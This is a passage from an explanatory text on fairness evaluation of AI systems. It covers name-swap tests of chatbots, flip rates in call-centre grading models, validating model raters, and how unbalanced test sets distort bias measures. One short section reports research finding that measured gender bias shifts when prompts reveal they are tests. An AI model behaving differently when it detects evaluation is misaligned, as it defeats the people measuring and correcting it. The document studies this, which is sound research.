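1. The team took the first messages from real ChatGPT conversations and removed personal information. The final set had 1.1 million messages.
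2. A language model sorted the messages into 66 tasks, such as writing a CV or a story.
3. Six OpenAI models answered messages under names typical of different groups, such as Mary and John.
4. GPT-4o compared pairs of answers and judged whether the difference between them fit a harmful stereotype.

The team used only first messages because a different reply might have led the user to write something different next.

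Chatbots can give different answers to the same question even when the name stays the same, so some pairs will look stereotyped by chance. One real user asked for projects for "ECE", an abbreviation that can refer to education or to engineering. Suppose the chatbot chose each meaning half the time for both women and men. In 25 percent of pairs, the woman would get education and the man engineering, which might look like a stereotype. In another 25 percent it would be the other way round. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtract one rate from the other:

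net rate = share of stereotyped pairs − share of reversed pairs

Here the net rate is 0. If the chatbot chose education for 60 percent of women and 40 percent of men, the stereotyped share would be 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and the reversed share would be 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so the net rate would be 20 percent.

For gender, the net rate on a random sample of messages was below 0.1 percent for every model, but it varied a good deal by task. GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model, had a rate above 2 percent when users asked for a story, while the other five models stayed below 1 percent on every task. An average over all requests would have hidden the higher rate for stories. The paper found no statistically significant differences in answer quality by gender or race.

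Little of what remained was due to chance. Across the 66 tasks, GPT-4o-mini's rate of reversed pairs was only about a tenth of its rate of stereotyped pairs, whereas random variation alone would have made the two equal. The team also expected bias to differ before and after reinforcement learning, the last stage of training, and the method detected a difference. On the tasks examined, the models' biases were roughly 3 to 12 times larger before reinforcement learning.

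The results are for OpenAI's 2024 models. Like other tests that only swap names, this one can't detect whether a model gives people worse answers because of how they write, and it misses any gap that builds up over a long conversation.

### Checking a rater that is itself a model

People could not have compared hundreds of thousands of answer pairs, and OpenAI did not want staff to read users' private chats. Using GPT-4o solved both problems, but it made the results depend on GPT-4o's judgement.

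The first version of the rater was far too sensitive. When the team told GPT-4o which answer had gone to a woman and which to a man, it labelled nearly any difference a harmful stereotype. When they swapped the labels, it often did so again, contradicting its first rating. They then hid the groups and asked GPT-4o which answer a stereotype would assign to which group. They also showed it each pair in both orders and averaged the results, since the order could influence its choice.

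To check the new version, the team recruited people to rate pairs of answers to publicly available messages. The gender comparison used 50 pairs. In the table, a correlation of 1 means that GPT-4o's ratings rose and fell exactly in line with people's average ratings. The last column shows how often GPT-4o and the human raters agreed on the direction of the difference.

| What they rated | Correlation with people | Same direction |
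|---|---|---|
| Gender stereotypes | 0.86 | 90.3% |
| Stereotypes, Asian and White names | 0.75 | 68.0% |
| Stereotypes, Black and White names | 0.67 | 74.0% |
| Stereotypes, Hispanic and White names | 0.34 | 41.8% |
| Which answer uses simpler language | 0.48 | 58.0% |
| Which answer uses more technical terms | 0.67 | 76.0% |

The low rates of gender stereotyping therefore have better support than the low rates for race. For Hispanic names, GPT-4o and the human raters agreed on the direction less than half the time. Such disagreement matters less when a rating is close to zero, but the correlation was also weak.

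Eloundou and colleagues also tried models from other companies as raters and report that these did not agree substantially better with people than GPT-4o did. That holds for gender, where no other model exceeded GPT-4o's correlation of 0.86. But for Hispanic names, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B reached 0.69, about twice GPT-4o's correlation. A tester who validates a rater only on gender could miss a better one for ethnicity.

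Human ratings are not always the better standard. When one user asked for tools similar to a particular program, GPT-4o rated the second of two lists as more technical with complete confidence, while the human raters leaned slightly towards the first. Experts might have agreed with GPT-4o's rating, because the second list contained more advanced products that most people don't know. GPT-4o also rated one of two grammar explanations as simpler with complete confidence, while people were almost evenly split. Ratings this sensitive can show a statistically significant gap between groups that no user would notice.

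The finding of equal answer quality also depends on GPT-4o's ratings, in this case of answers from GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model. If both models failed to account for the same needs of some users, the ratings would not show it.

### Judgements that flip

Companies use language models to check recorded customer service calls by answering questions such as "Did the agent resolve the issue for the customer?" The answers can affect agents' pay and promotion. They have gold labels, so a tester can compare accuracy with the effects of changing a name.

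Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, tested 18 models on 3,000 real call transcripts. They altered each transcript in ways that should not affect the verdict, such as changing the agent's name and pronouns. Their main measure is the counterfactual flip rate:

flip rate = pairs with different verdicts / all pairs

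The rate ranged from 5.41 percent for Claude 4 Sonnet to 12.95 percent for the small model Llama 3.2 3B. These figures are averages over 13 kinds of change, many of them unrelated to the agent's identity. The table shows the rates for some of these changes, averaged over the 18 models.

| Change | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Agent's gender | 6.78% |
| Agent's ethnicity, name only | 6.02% |
| Agent's ethnicity, name and language cues | 9.71% |
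| Agent's religion, name only | 6.25% |
| Agent's religion, name and language cues | 9.24% |
| Agent's politeness | 6.93% |
| Agent's past scores | 9.00% |
| Notes from earlier coaching | 16.44% |

The range of 5.41 to 12.95 percent therefore does not measure how often models changed their verdicts because of an agent's gender or ethnicity. The largest effect came from notes such as "needs more empathy", which reveal what an earlier reviewer thought of the agent.

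Models with similar accuracy could have very different flip rates. GPT-4o-mini matched the human labels on 79.45 percent of the original transcripts, and GPT-5-mini, on its low reasoning setting, matched them on 81.16 percent. But GPT-4o-mini's flip rate was 10.91 percent, while GPT-5-mini's was 6.28 percent.

Accuracy can be identical for both versions of the transcripts while many verdicts flip. Suppose a model judges 100 calls, once with a man's name for the agent and once with a woman's, and is right 80 times in each set. If it makes the same 20 mistakes both times, no verdict flips. If it never misjudges the same call twice, 20 verdicts change from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right. The accuracy gap is still zero, but the flip rate is 40 percent, so 40 agents would have received a different verdict under the other name.

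A flip rate doesn't show which group benefits. In the hiring experiment by Gao, Jiang and Yan, GPT-3.5-turbo's flip rate was 5.4 percent, but most of the flips cancelled out, leaving the gap of 1.92 points in favour of men. If all of them had cancelled out, the model would have had the same flip rate but no gender gap. The flips would still be a serious fault in a system that decides about individuals, but they would be arbitrary and wouldn't reflect a preference for one gender.

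### Separating the effect of a name from instability

Some models change their verdict when given the same transcript twice. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues measured this by running the original transcripts several times.

| Model | Flips after a change | Flips between repeated runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 5.41% | 1.33% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 10.57% | 0.00% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10.88% | 9.00% |

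The paper concludes that the changes have a systematic effect, because every model flipped its verdict more often after a change than it did at random. The difference varies widely. DeepSeek-R1 was so unstable that changing the transcript added less than two percentage points to its flip rate. Claude 3.5 Haiku looks similar in the first column, but it gave the same verdict every time it received the same text.

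Haiku's result still doesn't prove that it responded to identity. A model may give the same verdict on identical text and a different one after any small edit, especially when a call is borderline. Changing how politely the agent spoke flipped verdicts slightly more often than changing the agent's gender did. The higher rates for ethnicity and religion with language cues are ambiguous for the same reason. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues attribute them to hidden bias, but adding phrases such as "Gracias" or "Inshallah" also changes more of the text than replacing a name does.

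A better comparison would replace one man's name with another man's name. If changing John to Michael flips 6 percent of verdicts and changing John to Mary flips 7 percent, gender accounts for little of the effect. The names also have to match in other respects. One of the paper's gender examples replaces Michael with Priya, which also changes the agent's apparent ethnicity.

Without such a comparison, almost any difference can appear significant. Veldanda gave five models decisions, such as rejecting a job applicant, and asked them to explain each one. The 80 scenarios covered hiring, medical care, credit and legal judgments, and each had two versions that indicated different groups. Across the resulting 400 pairs, the two explanations differed in length by 29.9 words on average, and eight measures, including sentiment, hedging and reading level, all gave p-values below 10⁻⁶².

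Those p-values are weaker evidence of bias than they appear, because the test used absolute differences. If one explanation is 20 words longer for the woman and another is 20 words longer for the man, the average absolute difference is 20, although neither gender gets longer explanations overall. An absolute difference cannot be negative, so testing whether it is above zero mainly shows that the texts are not identical. Veldanda set the models to minimise randomness but reports no comparison with repeated runs or with two names from the same group.

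The signed differences are more informative. Explanations were 17.3 words longer for women than for men, 14.2 words shorter for Muslims than for Christians, and 2.2 words shorter for racial minorities than for White people. Four of the 25 comparisons in the table of signed results were significant at the 0.05 level, while chance alone would produce about one. The religion figures come from only eight scenarios, so they need repeating on a larger set.

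Even a reliable difference in length would be hard to interpret, because the longer explanations for women might contain useful reasons or padding, and no human readers judged them. Individual cases are the clearest cause for concern. Veldanda found that Qwen3 32B sometimes wrote fewer than ten words for one person and several detailed paragraphs for another in the same situation. An applicant who receives the short explanation has little to challenge in an appeal, regardless of which group usually fares worse.

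### When the wording reveals the purpose

People behave differently when they can guess what an experiment is about, so psychologists try to hide its purpose. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, examined whether language models have a similar problem. They found that measured gender bias changed depending on whether a prompt made it obvious that it was a test and whether it drew attention to gender. They looked for the effect across different task designs, types of bias and methods of measurement, so it is not specific to one benchmark.

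This is a problem for many of the tests described so far, since a model may be able to guess the purpose of a sentence written only to contrast "he" with "she". A model that gives balanced answers to such sentences may still write stories in which all the nurses are women. A model may also show more bias on the test than in its stories, if drawing attention to gender makes it rely on gender more.

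Wording can matter even when it reveals nothing about the purpose. When *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* reworded templates, the measured bias fell by as much as 81 percent on one task and rose by as much as 162 percent on another. In the OpenAI study, when the request was for "5" projects for "ECE", the chatbot's mix of education and engineering projects depended on the user's name. When the request said "some" instead of "5", the mix was the same for both names.

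The measured rate of stereotyping also depends on where the chatbot finds the user's name. Eloundou and colleagues supplied the name either through ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats or through a profile that users can write about themselves. The tasks with the most stereotyping were largely the same with both methods (r = 0.94), but GPT-4o-mini's rates were about twice as high when the name came from memory. A tester who used only the profile would have identified mostly the same tasks but underestimated how often the model stereotyped.

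Telling a model to be fair does not always reduce its measured bias. In the call-centre study, such instructions lowered the flip rate by 4.23 percentage points for Llama 4 Maverick but raised it by 0.26 points for Claude 3.5 Haiku. When Veldanda told Qwen3 32B to ignore personal characteristics, the average difference in the length of its explanations rose from 74 to 101 words, though the increase was not statistically significant.

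## How an unbalanced test set changes the measured gap

Changing only how many texts of each kind a test set contains can change the gap measured for the same system. Natural test sets are rarely balanced. In the occupation biographies, according to Orgad and Belinkov, women make up 91 percent of the nurses and 10 percent of the rappers. Some gaps change sign between this set and a balanced one, which has equal numbers of men and women in each occupation.

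"Unbalanced" can mean four different things, and they affect different scores.

| What is unequal | Example | What changes although the system does not |
|---|---|---|
| Group sizes | 9,000 men's biographies and 1,000 women's | Scores for the whole test set, but no score within a group |
| Base rates | 10% of the women are nurses and 1% of the men | Precision, F1, accuracy and the share of positive decisions |
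| Class sizes, when the system has to name the group | 900 sentences about men and 100 about women in a translation test | Precision and F1 for each gender |
| Difficulty | More of the women's texts are hard to classify | Potentially every score |

### Unequal group sizes

Suppose a test set contains 9,000 biographies of men and 1,000 of women. The number of men doesn't affect the women's TPR, FPR or precision, because all three are calculated from the women's biographies alone. If the tester deleted 8,000 of the men's biographies at random, the men's scores would stay the same on average but would be less certain, because they would be based on fewer people.

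Group sizes affect any overall score on the test set. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a test set with 90 examples from one group and 10 from another. A system that is right about everyone in the larger group and wrong about everyone in the smaller one has an accuracy of 90 percent. With the sizes reversed, its accuracy would be 10 percent. The gap between the groups is 100 percentage points in both cases, but a tester will see it only by scoring each group separately.

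An unbalanced test set also distorts measures that compare each group with the overall result. Suppose a classifier has a TPR of 0.90 for men and 0.70 for women. If half of the people it should find are women, the overall TPR is 0.80 and each group is 0.10 away from it. If only a tenth are women, the overall TPR is 0.88, so the men are 0.02 away and the women 0.18. The women's gap nearly doubles, although the classifier still finds the same share of them.

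### Unequal base rates

Precision depends on the base rate because it mixes people who belong to a class with people who don't. Let b be the share of a group who really are nurses. The classifier correctly labels a share TPR × b of the group as nurses and wrongly labels a share FPR × (1 − b), so

precision = TPR × b / (TPR × b + FPR × (1 − b))

A hypothetical classifier predicts "nurse" more readily for women than for men. Its TPR is 0.9 for women and 0.7 for men, and its FPR is 0.03 for women and 0.01 for men. The test set has 10,000 women, of whom 1,000 are nurses, and 10,000 men, of whom 100 are nurses.

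Among the women, the classifier correctly identifies 900 of the nurses and wrongly labels 270 other women as nurses, so its precision is 900/1,170, or 76.9 percent. Among the men, it correctly identifies 70 nurses and wrongly labels 99 other men as nurses, so its precision is 70/169, or 41.4 percent. Precision is therefore 35.5 percentage points higher for women.

Now suppose 500 people in each group are nurses. The classifier correctly labels 450 of the female nurses and mislabels 285 other women as nurses, for a precision of 61.2 percent. It correctly labels 350 of the male nurses and mislabels 95 other men, for a precision of 78.7 percent. Precision is now 17 points lower for women, although the classifier's TPR and FPR for each group have not changed.

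The next table adds more base rates. The gaps come from unrounded figures.

| Nurses among women | Nurses among men | Women's precision | Men's precision | Gap (women − men) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 76.9% | 41.4% | +35.5 |
| 10% | 10% | 76.9% | 88.6% | −11.7 |
| 5% | 5% | 61.2% | 78.7% | −17.4 |
| 1% | 1% | 23.3% | 41.4% | −18.2 |
| 50% | 50% | 96.8% | 98.6% | −1.8 |

Women are ahead only in the first row, where the base rates differ. When both groups have the same base rate, its level changes the size of the gap but not the sign. The formula shows why if we rewrite it in terms of odds:

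precision / (1 − precision) = (TPR / FPR) × b / (1 − b)

TPR/FPR is 30 for women and 70 for men, so if the base rates are equal, precision is always higher for men. For precision to be higher for women, a woman's odds of being a nurse have to be more than 70/30, or about 2.3, times a man's. If 1 percent of the men are nurses, this happens when more than about 2.3 percent of the women are.

Accuracy also depends on the base rate b, as in the invented CV test, and so does the share of people who get a positive decision, which equals TPR × b + FPR × (1 − b). Suppose a classifier has a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.02 for everyone. If 10 percent of the women and 1 percent of the men are nurses, it labels 9.8 percent of the women and 2.8 percent of the men as nurses. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) describes such a gap as a kind of base-rate fallacy,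 because it comes purely from the population the model is applied to. When base rates are equal, equal TPRs and FPRs guarantee equal shares of positive decisions.

#### A bias score that improved when sentences disappeared

Jigsaw's researchers at first measured bias in toxicity filters with pinned AUC. For each identity term, they combined the comments containing the term with an equal number drawn from the whole test set, then calculated how often a toxic comment in this mixture got a higher toxicity score than a harmless one. A lower value was supposed to indicate more bias against comments with that term.

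In *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019), Borkan, Dixon and colleagues tested pinned AUC on the template sentences from their earlier work. The word "gay" occurred in 1,514 of these, half of them toxic. They randomly deleted half of the harmless ones, which left 1,136 sentences, two thirds of them toxic. They repeated this 100 times and averaged the results. Pinned AUC rose from 0.87 to 0.91 for the early version of Perspective, which made the classifier seem less biased, and from 0.96 to 0.97 for the later version.

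The paper explains the rise by splitting pinned AUC into four comparisons, weighted by how many pairs of toxic and harmless comments each contributes. In the original test set, each has a weight of 25 percent. The early classifier's main fault was scoring harmless sentences with "gay" above toxic sentences without it. After the deletion, the weight of the comparison that exposes this fault falls to about 17 percent, while that of an easy comparison, between toxic sentences with "gay" and harmless sentences from the whole set, rises to about 34 percent.

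Pinned AUC worked as intended on the original templates because every term had equal numbers of toxic and harmless sentences. Real comments are rarely balanced this way, so the team recommended reporting the separate AUCs instead.

### When the system has to name the group

In most of the tests so far, gender is an attribute of the person, and the system predicts something else, such as an occupation. In a translation test like WinoMT, gender is itself the answer, because the system has to choose a masculine or feminine form. The F1 for women therefore depends on how many sentences are about men, since each man the system translates as a woman lowers the precision of the feminine forms.

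Suppose a translator gets the gender right for 80 percent of the men and 80 percent of the women, and always chooses the opposite gender when it is wrong. The table compares two test sets.

| Test set | Gender | Right | Wrongly given this gender | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 men, 1,000 women | Men | 800 | 200 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 men, 1,000 women | Women | 800 | 200 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
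| 900 men, 100 women | Men | 720 | 20 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| 900 men, 100 women | Women | 80 | 180 | 0.31 | 0.80 | 0.44 |

On the second test set, ΔG, the men's F1 minus the women's, is 43 points, even though the translator is equally accurate for women and men. It translates 20 percent of the 900 men as women, and these 180 errors lower the women's F1 because they are more than twice the number of women it translates correctly.

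WinoMT largely avoids the problem because it is balanced by gender. *How sensitive are translation systems to extra contexts?* (2022) lists another test set, SimpleGEN, with 1,404 men and 1,260 women. The even-handed translator would have a ΔG of about 1.7 points on SimpleGEN, which is small but could matter in a close comparison.

The effect is much larger in BUG, the collection of natural sentences, which has 82,270 with masculine pronouns and 26,149 with feminine ones. On BUG, the even-handed translator would have a ΔG of 20 points. A translator that always chose the masculine would have a ΔG of 86, compared with 67 on a balanced set. The mix therefore raises ΔG as well as accuracy. Levy and colleagues recognise the effect on accuracy, but they still regard ΔG as evidence of bias because it is a relative measure.

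Some published gaps are too large for the mix of genders to explain. For Russian, the m2m_100 system had a ΔG of 55.2 and an accuracy of 68.6 percent. A translator with that accuracy for both genders would have a ΔG of at most about 26 on these sentences. The mBART50 system's gap of 20.1 for Spanish, with an accuracy of 62.8 percent, is harder to interpret because the mix alone could have produced up to 27 points. The mix probably contributed less than that, since errors in which the program found no gender don't lower the precision for the other gender. Testing on the balanced part of BUG removes this uncertainty.

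The mix of sentences can also hide a preference for men. The English sentences that Rescigno and colleagues used have 356 masculine, 294 feminine and 909 ambiguous mentions of people. TowerInstruct's Italian translations gave these results:

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 31.8% | 48.6% | 38.3% |
| Women | 49.5% | 35.4% | 41.3% |

TowerInstruct has higher recall for men but slightly higher F1 for women. The reversal comes largely from the ambiguous mentions. The system used a masculine form for 215 of them and a feminine form for 35, and each of these choices lowers precision for the gender chosen. Defaulting to the masculine therefore lowers F1 for men. Without the ambiguous cases, F1 would be roughly 51 percent for men and 44 percent for women.

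Pronoun resolution doesn't have this complication. When a system decides whether "she" refers to the nurse or the farmer, the answer is a person in the sentence. A tester can score the sentences about women separately, and adding more sentences about men will not change the result.

### Unequal difficulty

TPR and FPR can also mislead when one group's texts are harder, much as average ratings did in the example of the chatbot that was worse at legal questions. Suppose a system is right about 95 percent of easy items and 60 percent of hard ones, whichever group they come from. If 80 percent of the men's items are easy, its accuracy for men is

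0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 60% = 88%

If only 40 percent of the women's items are easy, its accuracy for women is

0.40 × 95% + 0.60 × 60% = 74%

The 14-point gap is the difference in the share of easy items (40 points) multiplied by the difference in accuracy between easy and hard items (35 points). If the items are all biographies of surgeons, these percentages are true positive rates, so switching from precision to TPR would not remove the problem. Including equal numbers of women and men in every occupation would not remove it either, because the women's biographies could still be harder.

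The system could even be more accurate for women on both kinds of item, yet less accurate for them overall. If it were right about 96 percent of the women's easy items and 62 percent of their hard ones, its overall accuracy for women would still be 75.6 percent. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) illustrates it with admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, in autumn 1973. The university accepted 44 percent of the men who applied and 35 percent of the women. But most of the departments that the paper shows accepted a larger share of the women than of the men. Women and men tended to apply to different departments, and some departments accepted far fewer applicants than others.

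#### How base rates and difficulty can change together

If a tester deletes nurses at random, the base rate changes but TPR and FPR stay the same on average. Outside such an experiment, groups with different base rates often differ in other ways too. *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide to Selecting Context-Appropriate Fairness* (2024) takes an example from Grant (2023) in which a system predicts whether thieves will reoffend. Professional thieves have a 90 percent chance of reoffending, and amateurs a 10 percent chance. The system predicts that every professional will reoffend and that no amateur will.

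One group consists of 100 professionals and 10 amateurs. On average, 90 of the professionals and one of the amateurs reoffend. The system misses only the amateur among these 91 people, so its TPR is 99 percent. Of the 19 people who don't reoffend, it wrongly flags the 10 professionals, so its FPR is 53 percent.

The other group has 10 professionals and 100 amateurs, of whom 9 professionals and 10 amateurs reoffend. The system flags only the 9 professionals among these 19 reoffenders, so its TPR is 47 percent. It also wrongly flags one of the 91 people who don't reoffend, so its FPR is 1 percent.

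The TPR gap is 52 points, even though the system applies the same rule to every professional and every amateur. The review concludes that when base rates are unequal, a tester can't tell from such measures whether unfairness comes from biased data or from the base rates. That conclusion applies when the groups contain different kinds of case and the tester has no record of each case's kind, but it is too broad for a test set in which only the number of nurses changes.

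#### False alarms in speech recognition

Liu, Veliche and Peng (2021), in *Model-Based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR* (automatic speech recognition), simulated what happens when a tester ignores such a difference. They created 5,000 ten-word sentences for each of two groups, with a basic error rate of 5 percent of words. Group membership had no effect on errors, but a separate nuisance factor, which in a real test could be a noisy microphone, raised the error rate by about 11 percent (from 5 to about 5.5 percent of words) in the sentences where it was present.

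They repeated the simulation 1,000 times and recorded how often an ordinary comparison of error rates showed a significant gap. With a 95 percent confidence interval, a significant gap should appear in about 5 percent of runs.

| Factor present in one group | Factor present in the other | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of sentences | 50% | 4.9% |
| 60% | 40% | 12.1% |
| 70% | 30% | 29.8% |
| 90% | 10% | 83.3% |

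In the last row, one group's error rate was on average only 8.4 percent higher than the other's, but with 5,000 sentences per group, the difference was statistically significant in most runs. A larger test set would have produced more false alarms because it would have measured this misleading difference more precisely. Including the nuisance factor in the statistical model brought the false alarm rate back to about 5 percent, but testers can only include factors that someone has recorded.

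The team also compared men and women on two test sets from LibriSpeech, a collection of recorded speech. Men had a 14 percent lower error rate than women on one set and a 34 percent higher rate on the other. Both gaps were significant in an ordinary comparison. But the sets had only 40 and 33 speakers, and neither gap was significant once the analysis allowed for differences between individual speakers.

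A tester can sometimes design a test to be equally difficult for each group. Barocas and colleagues describe a study of five commercial speech recognition systems in which Black and White people said the same sequence of words. The systems still had higher error rates for Black speakers. Word choice could not explain the difference, so the likely source was the part of each system that models sound.

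### One classifier on three test sets

Orgad and Belinkov give the clearest demonstration that balancing a test set can reverse a gap. They tested a RoBERTa occupation classifier on three versions of the biographies. The original test set kept the natural proportions of women and men. For the subsampled set, they removed biographies until every occupation had equal numbers of each. For the oversampled set, they repeated biographies of the less common gender in each occupation until the numbers matched. The training data stayed the same, so any change in the results came from the test set.

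For each of the 28 occupations, they subtracted the men's score from the women's. They summarised these gaps in two ways. One was the correlation between the gap and the percentage of women in each occupation in the training data. A positive correlation means the classifier does relatively better for women in occupations with more women. The other was the sum of the gaps, which the paper describes as an absolute sum, so gaps in opposite directions don't cancel.

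| Measure | Original | Oversampled | Subsampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR gap, correlation | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| TPR gap, sum | 2.35 | 2.41 | 2.38 |
| Precision gap, correlation | 0.71 | −0.80 | −0.89 |
| Precision gap, sum | 1.87 | 2.59 | 3.69 |

The TPR results hardly changed. On all three sets, the classifier correctly classified a larger share of women than men in occupations with many women, and a larger share of men than women in occupations with many men. This agrees with what De-Arteaga and colleagues found with older classifiers.

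Balancing the test set reversed the precision results and widened the gaps. When the classifier called someone a nurse, it tended to be right more often about women on the original set, but more often about men on the balanced sets. The average gap (the sum of the gaps divided by 28) was 6.7 points on the original set, 9.3 on the oversampled set and 13.2 on the subsampled set.

In a permutation test, both balanced sums differed significantly from the original. For the correlation, the paper marks only the change to −0.89 as significant, although −0.80 is nearly as far from the original.

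#### Why the sign changed

Orgad and Belinkov attribute the reversal to how the classifier uses gender. More than 90 percent of the nurses in the training data are women, so the classifier learns to label women as nurses too readily. This lowers precision only slightly on the original test set, where a woman is much more likely than a man to be a nurse. On a balanced set, where women and men are equally likely to be nurses, the same tendency produces more wrong labels for each right one.

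If every occupation has as many women as men, so does the whole test set. The share of women who are nurses then equals the share of men who are nurses, and likewise for every other occupation. Balancing within each occupation therefore makes its base rate the same for women and men. By the precision formula, the two groups' precision can then differ only if their ratios of TPR to FPR differ.

That ratio is usually worse for the group that a stereotype favours, because a high TPR has little room to rise, while a low FPR can easily double or triple. In the invented nurse example, the classifier's tendency to label women as nurses raised its TPR from 0.7 to 0.9, an increase of less than a third, but tripled its FPR from 0.01 to 0.03.

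Balancing could also have changed the FPRs, because it changes the mix of other occupations. In the original set, the women who are not nurses include many dietitians, and the men who are not nurses include many software engineers. A classifier may be more likely to mistake a dietitian than a software engineer for a nurse. However, the correlation for the FPR gap barely changed, so differences in base rates remain the better explanation for the reversal.

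Someone who reported only precision on the original set could conclude that the classifier serves women better in nursing, and someone who used a balanced set could conclude the opposite. Both would have calculated correctly, but the first result applies to a pool where most nurses are women and the second to a pool where half are.

The correlations summarise a trend across occupations, so they don't imply that the precision gap changed sign in every one. For example, women make up 49 percent of the poets and 50 percent of the journalists, so balancing those occupations removes or repeats very few biographies. The experiment used only one classifier, RoBERTa, and one dataset, but the arithmetic behind the reversal isn't specific to RoBERTa and could produce the same result for any classifier with a similar tendency.

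### Changing the class balance for both groups

Orgad and Belinkov changed the base rates of women and men relative to each other. In *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance* (2024), Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues studied how six measures behave when a class is rare overall or when one group is much smaller than the other. The measures are the gaps in accuracy, TPR, FPR, precision, the share of positive decisions, and negative predictive value (the share of negative decisions that are correct).

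In the first part of their study, the team listed every possible way to distribute 56 examples over eight cells, without using a real classifier. Each cell is defined by one of two groups, one of two true classes and one of two predicted classes, such as "woman, qualified, rejected". They calculated the six gaps for each of the 553,270,671 distributions, then compared the results for different shares of positive examples and different group sizes.

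The accuracy gap and the gap in positive decisions were the most stable. The chance of finding no gap stayed nearly constant for them, but it rose sharply for some of the other measures when a class was rare. The TPR gap is one example. If the test set contains one qualified woman and one qualified man, the system either finds or misses each of them, so there are four possible outcomes, and the gap is zero in two of them. With 14 qualified people in each group, the gap is zero in only one of every 15 possible combinations of TPRs. If a group has no qualified members, its TPR is undefined because the formula divides by zero.

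Apart from such undefined cases, group size didn't affect the spread of possible TPR and FPR gaps, but the precision gaps became lopsided when the groups differed in size. This doesn't mean that adding more men at random would change a particular classifier's precision for men, because the list of combinations also includes test sets where the two groups have different base rates, and a group of two people can only have a base rate of 0, 50 or 100 percent.

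The method counts every combination once, including those in which the system is wrong about nearly everyone. Brzezinski and colleagues defend this choice by saying it requires few assumptions. The results therefore show which values a measure can take but are a poor guide to how often real classifiers produce them.

#### The test on census data

In the second part, the team trained six kinds of classifier to predict from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They drew samples of 1,100 people in which half were women and the share of high earners varied from 1 to 99 percent. They drew further samples in which half were high earners and the share of women varied from 1 to 99 percent. They trained the classifiers on two thirds of each sample and tested them on the rest, repeating this 50 times.

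The results broadly matched the first part. Changing the share of women made little difference to any of the measures. The TPR gap became unstable when high earners were rare, and the FPR gap did when low earners were rare. Precision and negative predictive value were even less stable. If 1 percent of a test set of about 363 people are high earners, it contains only about four of them, so a single mistake can change the women's or the men's TPR by 50 percentage points.

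The team trained the classifiers on the same proportions it tested them on, so the classifiers also changed from sample to sample. One of the six, a random forest, found only 2.9 percent of the high earners when they made up 1 percent of the sample, and 30 percent when they made up 10 percent. A classifier that misses nearly all the high earners can have a very small TPR gap because its TPR is close to zero for both groups. Unlike Orgad and Belinkov's experiment, this one therefore can't separate the effect of the test set from the effect of the training data.

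More importantly, the women and men in every sample had the same base rate. If 10 percent of a sample were high earners, so were 10 percent of the women and 10 percent of the men. (The paper gives an example with 55 poor and 55 rich women and 495 poor and 495 rich men. It introduces this as a sample with 10 percent high earners, but the counts fit a sample with 10 percent women. The base rates are equal either way.) The study therefore covers unequal group sizes and classes that are rare for everyone, but its census test does not cover unequal base rates between women and men, which reversed the precision gap in the biographies.

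This limits the advice of Brzezinski and colleagues, who consider the accuracy gap and the gap in positive decisions the most reliable measures for unbalanced data. That is reasonable if "reliable" means that the values vary little when a class is rare for both groups. But if the base rates differ between the groups, the gap in positive decisions changes directly with them, and the accuracy gap can change sign, as it did in the CV example. When a class is rare, a stable accuracy gap is also of little use for detecting differences in missed cases, because missed cases barely lower accuracy, as with the tweets about pies.

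Their advice to use precision gaps mainly on data with fairly balanced classes and groups is better supported, and the biographies give a separate reason to be careful.

### Language models on balanced and natural test sets

The make-up of the test set also affects recent claims about language models. In *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined why earlier studies reported good results for prompts meant to make a model's predictions fairer. These prompts turn a person's record into a sentence and include a few solved examples, which the tester chooses to reduce bias. The earlier studies used test sets with equal numbers of people from each group and in each class.

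Li and colleagues tested such prompts on the census data, mainly with GPT-4o-mini. They used two test sets of 512 people each. One was balanced by income and by sex or race, and the other was drawn at random, so it kept the natural proportions. They repeated the comparison three times with different samples.

On average, the gap in positive decisions was 138.4 percent larger on the natural set than on the balanced one, the TPR gap was 49.7 percent larger, and the average of the TPR and FPR gaps was 36.2 percent larger. Four of the six differences the team tested were significant. The paper's introduction presents the same figures as improvements from balancing, which is confusing because no gap can shrink by more than 100 percent. Balancing the set reduces the gap in positive decisions by about 58 percent.

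Balancing therefore made these models look fairer, but it increased the precision gaps in the biographies. A tester can't assume that balancing will always shift the result in the same direction.

Base rates can explain much of the change in positive decisions. Men in the census data are more likely than women to have high incomes, so even a model with the same TPR and FPR for both groups would predict high incomes for a larger share of the men. Li and colleagues attribute the differences in general to removing this kind of imbalance.

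However, unequal base rates alone should not have changed the TPR gap, and chance may account for part of the increase. The balanced test set for sex had 128 high-earning women, while a random sample of 512 people from these data contains only around twenty, so the random sample gives a much less certain estimate of the women's TPR. The study also averaged absolute gaps, so chance differences in opposite directions could not cancel out. Veldanda's comparison of explanation lengths has the same problem.

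## Rebalancing a test set and what each method costs

A tester can correct the proportions of a natural test set in five ways. Each can give women and men the same base rates, but most don't remove differences in difficulty.

| Method | Equal base rates | Equal difficulty | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsampling | Yes | No | Discards examples |
| Oversampling | Yes | No | Makes a few people look like many |
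| Weighting | Yes | Only for differences the tester has recorded | Needs examples of every kind from both groups |
| Counterfactual pairs | Yes | Yes, if both versions read naturally | Tests only the signal that the tester changes |
| Collecting more examples | Yes, with enough of them | No | Time and labelling |

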